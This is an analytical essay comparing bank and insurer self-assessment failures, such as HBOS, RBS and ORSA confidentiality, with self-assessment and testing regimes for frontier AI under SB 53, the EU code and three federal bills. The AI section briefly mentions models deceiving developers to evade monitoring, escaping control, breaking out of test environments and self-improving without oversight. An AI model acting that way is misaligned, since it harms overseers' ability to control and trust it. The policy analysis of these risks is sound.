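From 2008 to 2011 HBOS recorded impairments of £52.6bn, including £21.9bn in the Corporate Division. The FCA and PRA ran simple tests to see how much of the corporate loss the bank could have foreseen. In two tests, they took the credit ratings of HBOS's corporate loans in December 2006, applied default rates from past periods, and assumed that the bank would lose 45% of each loan that defaulted. In another, they used the loss rates from the 1990s recession.

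| Method | Loss in the Corporate Division |
|---|---|
| Default rates from 1989 to 1993 | £9bn to £12bn |
| Loss rates from 1991 to 1995 | About £10bn |
| Default rates from 2008 to 2012 | £5bn to £8bn |
| Losses HBOS recorded, 2008 to 2011 | £21.9bn |

In 2006, HBOS could have run the tests based on the 1990s, which would have shown about half of the eventual loss. The third test, which uses default rates from the crisis, suggests that bad luck explains only part of the rest. At those rates, loans with these ratings should have lost £8bn at most, so HBOS's loans were probably worse than their ratings implied. The comparison is rough, because the Corporate Division kept growing after 2006 and British commercial property did worse than in the 1990s.

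Even a sound stress test might not have led HBOS to hold more capital. The bank made a pre-tax profit of £5.5bn in 2007, and its managers could have argued that a few years of profits would cover a loss of £10bn. They had relied on strong profits to conclude from their own stress tests that the bank needed no extra capital.

### Royal Bank of Scotland: a lenient standard

In its ICAAP, RBS calculated how much capital would cover its losses with 96% confidence, which leaves a one-in-25 chance each year of losing more. Other British banks almost always used between 99.5% and 99.9%. When RBS repeated the calculation at 99.9% at the FSA's request, the capital it needed on top of the Pillar 1 minimum rose from £4bn to £7.1bn.

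The FSA judged the ICAAP too weak to set a final figure, but it did not require the £7.1bn either. An add-on that large would have been far larger than other banks'. Supervisors also worried about having to explain why they had "so massively underestimated" the risks under the old rules. They gave RBS temporary guidance of 110% of its Pillar 1 requirement plus £1.7bn, which they intended to replace within six months. As the crisis grew, senior FSA staff prioritised other work on RBS's capital.

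In May 2007 the FSA also told banks that it would not use Pillar 2 reviews to take back the capital savings they made under Basel II. If a bank had honestly reported a general shortage of capital in its ICAAP, that finding would therefore have conflicted with the FSA's policy.

In March 2008 an RBS board paper still predicted that the bank's total capital ratio would be above 11% at the end of the month. On 3 April RBS told the FSA that the ratio was about 9.01%, slightly below the guidance of 9.10%, and a week later it was 8.72%. Like HBOS, RBS had assumed that its plans would work in a crisis. It had counted on a £62bn reduction in risk-weighted assets from models that the FSA had not yet approved, and on issuing £2.3bn of capital instruments, which it then decided not to do because markets were poor.

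The Financial Services Authority concluded that demanding the extra £3.1bn might have made RBS raise capital sooner, but would not have saved it. RBS raised £12bn from shareholders in spring 2008, and the government later put in £45.5bn.

### Northern Rock: a bank that ran out of funding

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that grew by borrowing from other banks and investors. In June 2007 it had £113.5bn of assets and £1.95bn of shareholders' equity, and customer deposits provided only £30.1bn of its funding, about 27% of the total (Hall 2009, *The sub-prime crisis, the credit crunch, Northern Rock and beyond*).

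When markets froze in August 2007, Northern Rock could not replace its borrowing. On 14 September the Bank of England announced emergency support, after the FSA confirmed that Northern Rock was solvent. The announcement frightened depositors, who began the first nationwide run on a British bank in 140 years. By the end of December, Northern Rock owed the Bank of England more than £25bn.

A capital assessment would have done little about this directly. If it had led Northern Rock to double its equity, the bank would have had another £1.95bn to set against a funding gap of more than £25bn. More capital might have reassured some lenders, but the bank mainly needed longer-term funding and assets it could sell quickly.

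Northern Rock's managers had run stress tests and told a parliamentary committee that the testing was "sufficient". They described themselves as victims of "wholly unexpected events". But stress tests are meant to examine unlikely events, and a lender that depended so heavily on markets for funding had an obvious reason to ask what would happen if they closed.

The FSA admitted to the same committee that its monitoring of Northern Rock had been inadequate in some ways. In its later report on RBS, the FSA said that supervisors of Northern Rock had partly failed to follow its approach, while supervisors of RBS had mostly followed it, but the approach itself was flawed. It gave low priority to liquidity, meaning a bank's ability to pay what it owes on time, and there was no international liquidity standard to make up for this.

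### Do banks understate risk when it saves them capital?

Three failed banks can show how self-assessment goes wrong, but not whether banks in general skew their estimates in their own favour. Economists have looked for this bias by comparing banks' predictions with outcomes or with other banks' predictions.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German business loans during the introduction of Basel II. Basel II let large banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default, and a lower estimate reduced the capital they had to hold. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose estimates set its capital requirement and others whose estimates did not.

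This made it possible to compare the estimates of two banks that lent to the same company in the same year. Both estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, so their answers should have been similar. Behn and colleagues found that the estimate was 22% to 29% lower where it determined the bank's capital requirement. If an unbiased estimate were 0.38%, which was the median, the lower one would be about 0.27% to 0.30%, and the capital requirement would be roughly 12.5% to 17.5% lower.

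Banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans with lower default estimates, which suggests that their lending staff knew the loans were not especially safe. The bias was larger at banks short of capital. The link between capital requirements and actual losses was weaker where the rules gave banks more discretion. If banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, their capital requirement for these loans would have risen by €34.7bn, or 76%.

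The estimates were least accurate for loans made after the reform. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when a portfolio moved to the new system, so the banks do not seem to have simply lowered their old estimates. Behn and colleagues compare this pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

Banks also estimate how much they could lose on the securities they trade. Their usual measure is value at risk, often set at the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. If losses exceed it much more often, the bank's estimate was too low. RBS's daily trading losses began to exceed its estimates in August 2007, sometimes by a factor of eight.

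Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic underreporting of bank risk*, used data from 2002 to 2013 on banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. They tested whether a bank with less equity relative to its assets in one quarter had more breaches of its self-reported risk levels in the next. Their first draft, from 2014, reported that a fall in equity of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample, led to three times as many breaches. Under-reporting was especially high when the whole financial system was under stress.

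A bank with little capital might under-report its risk just because its model is poor. Begley and colleagues tested this explanation using a feature of the Basel rules that abruptly changes the expected gain from under-reporting. The results supported a link between under-reporting and saving capital.

Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared US banks that had lent to the same borrower through a shared loan. Banks with less capital tended to estimate a lower probability that the borrower would default. Since the borrower was the same, differences between the banks' customers cannot explain this.

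The studies differ on timing. Behn and colleagues found the bias in every year to 2012, through a downturn and a recovery, so it was not specific to the crisis. The claim that self-assessments fail most when supervisors most need them relies mainly on evidence about trading.

These studies examined estimates that fed directly into the minimum capital formula, not ICAAPs. A bank has a similar incentive in its ICAAP, but the supervisor has more chance to correct the figure.

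### Three replies to the sceptics

Defenders of self-assessment can reply that Pillar 2 had barely started. The FCA and PRA agree that it came "too late to have an impact" on HBOS. Most of the loans that caused the bank's failure were already on its books when the FSA's new figure took effect. The failures of HBOS and RBS therefore provide little evidence of how well an established system of ICAAPs would have restrained them.

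But the late start doesn't explain why HBOS's own figures were so low. The bank had been running stress tests for years, had information about its own loans, and could have looked up the losses of the 1990s as easily as the official investigators did later. The tests also had no explicit link to its capital requirement, so HBOS's optimism did not depend on the direct incentive that Behn and colleagues measured, although the bank still had commercial reasons to look safe. A supervisor who removed the link between a self-assessment and capital would reduce one source of bias, but not the one seen at HBOS.

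Another reply is that the banks ran out of cash, which a capital assessment could not have prevented. That is largely true of Northern Rock. HBOS also ran out of cash first, but lenders were withdrawing because they doubted that it was solvent. HBOS had £21.5bn of equity at the end of September 2008 and lost £21.3bn from then until the end of 2011. That loss was after £5.9bn of help from Lloyds, which had taken it over, through a payment to HBOS and gains on buying back HBOS's debt. Without that help, HBOS would have lost about £27.2bn, more than all of its equity.

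These figures don't fully separate a shortage of capital from a shortage of cash. The panic of 2008 deepened the recession, which increased HBOS's loan losses, so the bank might have lost less in calmer markets. Still, the tests based on the 1990s show that an ordinary severe recession would have produced large losses even without a bank run.

The last reply is that the supervisor was at fault, because HBOS might have produced a better assessment if the FSA had examined loan files and questioned the stress tests. The FSA's treatment of the bank's models for corporate loans gives this some support. In June 2007 the FSA declined to approve them without further work, and HBOS's chairman wrote to protest. It approved them that September on conditions that, by HBOS's estimate, raised the bank's risk-weighted assets by £5.9bn. The FSA's challenge changed the figure, but the crisis showed that even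 the corrected models greatly underestimated risk.

The FSA's figures were also far too low. At the end of 2007 HBOS held £7.1bn more capital than the FSA's guidance called for, so the guidance did not force it to raise more. The FCA and PRA estimate that HBOS would have needed about £27bn of additional high-quality capital to absorb its losses and still meet today's basic minimum. Because the bank's and the FSA's figures were both so far off, the HBOS record can't show whether a more demanding supervisor would have corrected the bank or made the same mistake.

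The German study separates the explanations better. The same banks held loans with biased and unbiased estimates at the same time, under the same supervisors, so general weaknesses in a bank's staff or supervision should have affected both groups. The estimates were lower where they saved capital, which suggests that the incentive to save capital caused the bias. Supervisors had approved the models in advance, but this did not remove the bias. The study does not show how much of it a supervisor could have removed by checking the estimates against actual defaults every year and raising the capital requirement when the estimates were too low.

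The quality of a bank's ICAAP was a poor guide to whether the bank would survive. The FSA thought HBOS's ICAAP was among the better ones and RBS's was inadequate, and both banks failed. But the official inquiries covered only banks that had collapsed. Without a similar study of the ICAAPs of banks that survived, such as HSBC, we cannot tell whether those banks assessed themselves more honestly or had made safer loans.

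## Three views of a self-assessment regime for frontier AI

The official tests of HBOS's loans relied on default rates from past recessions. AI developers have no comparable record of past catastrophes, but California and the EU already require them to assess the risk of one. Lawmakers disagree about what should happen next. Some want developers to publish their assessments, some want developers to send the government fuller versions in confidence, and some want the government, or inspectors it licenses, to test the models and have the power to stop a release.

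California's law grew out of a state report on frontier AI policy, not insurance regulation, so the comparison with ORSAs and ICAAPs is only an analogy.

The analogy is weakest on measurement, because AI has no agreed counterpart to the capital ratio. Suppose an AI developer finds that its model answers 70% of expert questions about handling viruses, and that its filters block 99% of dangerous requests. No accepted formula turns those two numbers into a margin of safety. The harm from the 1% of dangerous requests that get through depends on who is asking and how often they can try again. A developer with $50bn could pay for $1bn of property damage, but money could not make up for fifty deaths. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom favours independent verification of AI, calls the technology "hard to measure" in an endorsement reprinted by Capitol Releases.

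### Developers assess themselves and publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500m of revenue in the previous year.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage. The harm must result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

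California's definition also requires the harm to arise from a single incident. If a model stole $10m from each of 200 companies in separate incidents, the $2bn total would apparently fall outside the definition. A federal draft bill of June 2026 dropped this condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

A large developer has to produce four kinds of document:

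| Document | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days | Public |
| Model report | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident report | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |

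In the framework, the developer explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Under the law, the developer chooses the thresholds and tests, much as an insurer chooses its own stresses under the US insurance manual.

The model report covers a particular model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

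The summaries of internal use cover models that the public may never see. A developer can use a new model on its own code and research months before releasing it, and with that access, the model could do harm before its release. The incidents that developers must report include some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1m per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or file a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The last of these goes further than the US insurance model act, which penalises only late reports. But $1m is a small sum for these companies, since a developer with $10bn of annual revenue takes in that much in under an hour.

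New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and the amended text is close to California's law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and penalties can reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The Act gives oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department also supervises New York's insurers and receives their ORSA reports. Illinois has enacted a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three states.

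*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes the best case for this approach. Because AI changes so quickly, legislating early may lock in the wrong rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets the companies design their own safeguards, since they have most of the technical expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. The report doesn't present the law as sufficient, and it calls for California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's writers and advisers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the filings, so they now have a stake in how the law works.

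The trouble is that the developer sets the standard and then reports on whether it has met it. Suppose its framework promises extra safeguards once a model can design a new pandemic virus without human help. Its latest model can't do that, but it can guide a novice through making a known virus. The developer can release the model without the extra safeguards, publish an accurate report and still comply with its framework. Similarly, an insurer's chief risk officer can honestly sign an ORSA report that contains a bad correlation assumption. Penalizing developers for breaking their frameworks also gives them a reason to promise little.

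Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, makes the objection more bluntly in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." She complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies.

California may not keep this approach for long. On 18 November it released a report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, that recommends emergency shutdown orders and independent monitors in AI companies. It also recommends that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more powerful successors without human help. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January, according to *Policy can still work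 on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Developers tell the government more, in confidence

Safety frameworks have spread beyond the American states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus around them, even though the US government has opposed state regulation. In the EU, the regulator is the main reader of such a framework.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025.

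A developer that signs the code's safety chapter sends its framework to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and normally sends a report on each model before releasing it. The code names four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer describes its tests and safeguards and must justify its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. This justification is closer to the statement a bank's board signs for the ECB than to the American ORSA signature. The public may get a summary, but only if publishing it would help reduce the risk.

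The Commission gained enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The maximum for the developer with $10bn of revenue would be $300m. A developer that doesn't sign the code must show another way that it complies with the Act.

The US federal government has taken a different approach to obtaining private information. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model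 Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises them to consider allowing for that period in their release plans.

The framework resembles the EU code in its secrecy, but it is hardly a self-assessment, because officials get the model and measure one kind of danger themselves. In an ORSA, the supervisor receives the firm's own reasoning.

Confidential exchange lets developers and officials share details that would be dangerous to publish. If a model finds a way into the software that runs hospitals, the developer can show officials each step, which would be reckless in a public report. Officials may know which systems a hostile state is trying to attack, while the developer probably doesn't. Keeping the tests secret also makes it harder to train a model to do well on them. Confidentiality may or may not make developers more candid.

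The drawback is that outsiders can't see what standard the government applies, or whether participation is really voluntary. The Center for American Progress gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as an example. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a limited preview for trusted partners and told officials which partners were taking part. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress concludes that this made government approval a formal step before release, although no statute requires it.

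OpenAI complied with the request, so its case doesn't show what would have happened if it had refused. But a company that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model has little reason to test this by refusing.

On 4 August, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) announced a letter in which five Democratic senators complained of "opaque standards" in the review of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked who makes the decisions, under what legal authority, whether independent experts could take part, and whether officials would use export controls to keep foreign nationals in the United States from using a model. A developer under the voluntary framework may not know what standards its model has to meet, whereas a bank that disagrees with its supervisor's capital figure can look up the method behind it.

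The administration has since moved towards outside checks. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### The government tests or approves the models

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

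The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three views. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after releasing a longer discussion draft. The July bill builds on the state laws, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). It would require all frontier developers to publish a report on each new model, and large ones to also report catastrophic risks to the government, including risks from internal use. The maximum penalty is $1m per violation per day, so a report 90 days late could cost $90m, compared with $1m in California.

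The bill's main addition is a class of private inspectors called independent verification organisations, which the government would license. The largest developers would have to use one. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

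Trahan released a revised version on 19 November. It treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and sets a federal minimum that states can exceed, whereas the July bill would have overridden some new state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organisations for testing.

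Representatives Don Beyer, Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Maloy is a Republican, which makes the Act the only bipartisan bill of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties.

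| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators |
| Release | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Needs prior approval | Must meet federal standards; Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Self-improving AI | Counts as a catastrophic risk | No direct limits | Government can require limits on the pace of development |

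Suppose a developer finishes a model that can break into company networks without human help, and the regulator is too busy to reach a decision. Under FRONTIER, which relies on blocking orders, the developer could release the model once it had met its reporting and verification duties. Under MONITOR, which relies on licensing, it would have to wait. The regulator's delays therefore hold up the developer under a licensing system, while under a system of blocking orders they can expose the public to a dangerous model. Under SAFE, the evaluators would already have tested the model before the developer's own staff could start using it.

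SAFE would also let CAISI require a developer to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development, and to keep to those limits. Hashim and colleagues consider this the bill's most important feature, because it would let CAISI in effect ban fully automated AI research. Financial supervisors have rarely intervened so strongly. When HBOS grew rapidly, for example, the FSA raised its capital requirement rather than limiting its lending.

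The strongest argument for government testing is that developers have too much to gain from a reassuring result. A developer that finds its model dangerous may have to postpone a launch while its competitors go ahead. Behn and colleagues measured the resulting bias in German banks. Nobody has done the same for AI, but the incentive looks at least as strong. Under SAFE, a developer could not choose an easy test, just as a large American bank cannot choose a mild recession for the Federal Reserve's stress test.

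Developers have also tried to shape the rules. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are today.

But the government may not know how to test these models either. The Federal Reserve can draw on decades of data about loan losses in recessions. The Washington Examiner article argues against leaving the testing to CAISI because "the tests don't exist yet", and says competing private verifiers would develop them faster. Outside consultants produced HBOS's mistaken one-in-5,000 estimate, which is a reason for caution about relying on private verifiers. Licensing could prevent some such mistakes if the regulator withdrew licences from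 verifiers that were too lenient, but the regulator would first need to be able to recognise a lenient assessment.

A regulator also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a requirement for assessment before release would only be as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. That seems right for now, since the workload would be small compared with insurance, where US insurers file roughly 300 ORSA reports each year. The July version of FRONTIER did little to provide the capacity. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill made a new Under Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing verifiers and writing most of the rules, but created the post in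 one line of its definitions.

Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when its current term ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The lead sponsors may find the next Congress more receptive. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to act on AI (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

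Even if SAFE passed quickly, most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. If it became law on 1 March 2027, they would apply from 1 September 2028. The Commerce Secretary would gain the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but for most of those 18 months would have to use it without the safety standards and resident evaluators that the bill is meant to provide.

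## Does legal confidentiality make self-assessments more candid?

AI developers may tell officials in private what they would never publish, and the EU's code of practice and the voluntary federal framework both depend on their doing so. US insurance law goes further by keeping an insurer's ORSA report out of many lawsuits as well as withholding it from the public.

Suppose the chief risk officer of the insurer with the hurricane exposure suspects that the company has set aside $100m too little for old liability claims. In a frank report, the officer would say so and explain why. But if a policyholder suing over an unpaid claim could read that passage to a jury, the company's lawyers would probably ask the officer to soften it or to raise the matter by phone instead. The supervisor would then receive a less candid report.

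Critics reply that secrecy also protects weak assessments and the supervisors who accept them. HBOS told the FSA that it needed less capital than even the standard formula required, and no outside analyst could question the figure. FSA staff worried about having to explain how they had underestimated the risks at RBS. The public learned the details from official reports published three years after RBS failed and seven years after HBOS did.

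A confidential report may be more candid than a public one and still do less good if the few people who read it cannot or will not challenge it.

### What Section 8 protects

Section 8 of the NAIC model act protects the ORSA report and any related information that a commissioner holds. This material is exempt from public-records requests and subpoenas. In private civil lawsuits, it is also exempt from discovery, the procedure by which each side makes the other hand over documents, and it cannot be used as evidence. The commissioner and anyone who received the material under the commissioner's authority may not testify about it in those lawsuits, even voluntarily.

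The commissioner may share the report with other financial regulators in the United States and abroad, with the NAIC, and with consultants. Each recipient must confirm in writing that it will keep the report confidential and has the legal authority to do so. The authority requirement matters because an agency subject to a broad open-records law might promise confidentiality and then have to release the report. Sharing the report does not waive any privilege that already applied. Without that rule, an insurer that showed its supervisor a lawyer's memo might lose the right to withhold the memo from someone suing it.

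The NAIC and consultants face extra conditions. The commissioner keeps ownership of the information, and they may not store it in a permanent database after finishing their analysis. If they receive a subpoena for it, they must promptly tell the insurer and let it intervene in court. An agreement with a consultant also needs the insurer's written consent.

Section 8 removes the insurer's fear of competitors and some of its fear of private lawsuits, but it doesn't protect the insurer from its supervisor. The commissioner can use the report in any regulatory or legal action that is part of the commissioner's official duties, so an insurer that admits to a $100m shortfall may still face an examination or an order to fix it.

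The act justifies the secrecy on the grounds of trade secrets and competitive harm, and does not mention candour. Foley & Lardner reported in 2012 that the NAIC expected the act to satisfy insurers' concerns about confidentiality. The ACLI later asked for matching language in the rules on liquidity stress tests, according to NAIC meeting materials. Insurers clearly value the protection, but this doesn't show that it makes their self-assessments more candid.

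States have enacted Section 8 with small changes. The Wisconsin Legislature's *2013 Wisconsin Act 279* (2014) requires the NAIC and consultants to return or destroy an insurer's information within two years of finishing their analysis. Under the same statute, anyone seeking other non-public documents from insurers can argue in court that the public interest in releasing them substantially outweighs the harm to the insurer. The legislature exempted ORSA reports from this test, so a Wisconsin judge cannot weigh the public interest in releasing them.

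### The report and the facts behind it

Section 8 applies to the copy in the commissioner's office. NAIC's *Insurance Data Security Model Law (#668) FAQs* confirms that these protections do not prevent subpoenas or discovery requests sent directly to the insurer. A policyholder suing an insurer can therefore request the insurer's copy of the ORSA and the claims data behind it, and can question the chief risk officer under oath. The insurer may object that the material contains trade secrets or legal advice, but Section 8 would give that objection little support.

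The lawyer who reviews a draft report cannot promise the chief risk officer that no jury will see it, which considerably weakens the argument that legal confidentiality makes self-assessments more candid.

NCOIL's *Insurance Compliance Self-Evaluative Privilege Model Act* (1998), from an association of state legislators who work on insurance, gives stronger protection to a different kind of document, an insurer's audit of its own compliance with the law. The privilege applies wherever the document is, including in the company's files, and stops lawyers from questioning employees about the audit. In a civil case, a judge who has read the document privately can order its release only if the company is claiming the privilege for a fraudulent purpose or the privilege does not apply. In a criminal case, prosecutors can also obtain evidence of an offence if they have a compelling need for it and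 cannot reasonably get it elsewhere.

NCOIL's privilege covers only voluntary audits. It excludes documents required by law, information a regulator observes, and information obtained from an independent source. Because the law requires an ORSA, the privilege doesn't cover it. An insurer that files one has strong protection for the copy the supervisor holds, but perhaps no protection for the copy it keeps.

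Companies have also asked courts to recognise a self-evaluative privilege where no statute creates one. Courts have rarely applied it to compliance audits, according to FindLaw. According to Adams and Reese's *scope of privilege for environmental compliance audits*, one court considering the question relied heavily on the views of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which argued that such privileges "shield evidence of wrongdoing".

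US courts recognise a bank examination privilege, which protects supervisors' opinions and recommendations and the bank's replies to them, but generally not purely factual material. The privilege belongs to the supervisor, and a judge can override it for good cause. In a lawsuit over a failed bank, the bank's loan figures would be easier to obtain than an examiner's criticism of them.

EU law binds the ECB's staff to professional secrecy. They may normally disclose what they learn about banks only in a summary or aggregate form that does not identify any one bank. Criminal cases are an exception. Once a bank is bankrupt or being wound up, staff may also disclose confidential information in civil and commercial proceedings, unless it concerns third parties who tried to rescue the bank.

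| | What it protects | Can a court order disclosure? | Does protection weaken after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 8 | The supervisor's copy of the ORSA | Not to private litigants, but they can ask the insurer for its own copy | No |
| NCOIL privilege | Voluntary compliance audits, wherever held | Only in narrow cases, such as fraud | No |
| US bank examination privilege | Supervisors' opinions and the bank's replies | Yes, for good cause | A judge can take it into account |
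| ECB secrecy duty | Information that supervisors receive | In criminal cases | Yes |

The last column matters most to the critics, because after a failure the public has the best reason to ask what the supervisor knew. Section 8 has no such exception, so publication requires the insurer's written consent however long ago it failed. In a US liquidation the commissioner normally takes control of the insurer and could presumably consent on its behalf, but would then be deciding whether to publish evidence about their own work.

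### Why a firm may prefer not to know

The best-developed theory of this problem comes from environmental law. The Coors Brewing Company paid for a costly review of its Colorado brewery and discovered that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. When it reported this, the state sought more than $1m in fines, although the state would never have known about the emissions without the review. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to introduce a model of why ordinary fines discourage companies from investigating themselves.

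Here is a simple version with invented numbers. A factory is causing $10m of harm, which it could stop for $6m if it knew the cause. If the company investigates, it creates records, and the regulator has a 50% chance of discovering the harm. If it does not, the chance is 20%. The regulator wants a company that has found the problem to take the full $10m into account, so it sets the fine at $20m:

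- After investigating, the company expects to pay 50% × $20m = $10m in fines. It would rather spend $6m on the repair.
- If it never investigates, it expects to pay 20% × $20m = $4m.

Ignorance costs $4m, while knowledge costs $6m plus the price of the investigation. The company therefore doesn't look, and the harm continues.

Secrecy alone would not solve this. Suppose a privilege kept the investigation's records from the regulator and brought the chance of discovery back down to 20%. Investigating would no longer raise the company's expected fine, but if the company found the problem, it would still leave it unrepaired because the repair would cost $6m and the expected fine would be $4m.

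Pfaff and Sanchirico propose higher fines for companies that failed to investigate. In the example, if the fine for those companies were $50m, the expected fine for not investigating would be 20% × $50m = $10m. The company would then investigate whenever investigating cost less than $4m, which is also when society gains from it. But regulators cannot easily see how hard a company looked, so they would have to rely on signs such as whether the company itself disclosed the violation and took corrective action.

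An insurer has to carry out an ORSA, but it can do so less thoroughly, for example by testing against a mild hurricane. A supervisor who followed Pfaff and Sanchirico's logic would respond more severely to a risk the insurer never examined than to one it examined and got wrong. The insurer's supporting documents would help the supervisor tell the difference, but the model act penalises only late reports.

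### What happened when states protected environmental audits

Starting in the 1990s, many US states made environmental audits privileged, reduced the penalties for violations that companies found and reported, or both. Other states did neither, so researchers could compare the states.

The most direct evidence on candour is the National Conference of State Legislatures' survey of 988 manufacturing facilities. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, report results separately for states with a law granting privilege or immunity, states with only an agency policy that encouraged audits, and states with neither.

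| Share of facilities | Audit law | Policy only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out audits four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Carrying out audits at the time of the survey | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit | 28% | 29% | 29% |

The disclosure figures cover only facilities that were carrying out audits. The first column doesn't stand out, as it should if legal protection made companies more willing to look for problems and disclose them. Auditing grew by four percentage points in states with a law and by seven in states with no legal protection. Most of the managers in states with a law also said it had made no difference to their audits.

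Only 41% of the facilities contacted took part in the survey, and the groups were small enough, at a few hundred each, that it could have missed an effect of several percentage points. The EPA, which had opposed these laws for a decade, paid for the survey and employed Stoner and Miller, but it did not write the questions or conduct the interviews.

Companies seemed to respond more to inspectors than to confidentiality. In the survey, 90% of facilities said that finding and fixing violations before an inspector did was a very important reason for their audits. In 1996 the EPA wrote to 22 steel mills in the Midwest, offering lower penalties for violations they disclosed and warning that inspections would follow in 1997. Twelve disclosed violations. Neither the offer nor the threat involved secrecy, but because the letters combined them, we can't tell which worked.

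Economists have also studied whether privilege laws improved environmental results, and they disagree. In *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, Stafford (2005) followed about 9,500 facilities that handled hazardous waste from 1992 to 2001. She estimated that a typical facility had an 18% chance of a violation in a given year under the EPA's own audit policy, and a 15% chance in a state that also granted privilege. The chance of an inspection also fell, from 31% to 28%, though her method tries to correct for undetected violations. She suggests that privilege may have encouraged companies to audit themselves and fix problems early. But only five states offered privilege without immunity, so the estimate may reflect something else about those states.

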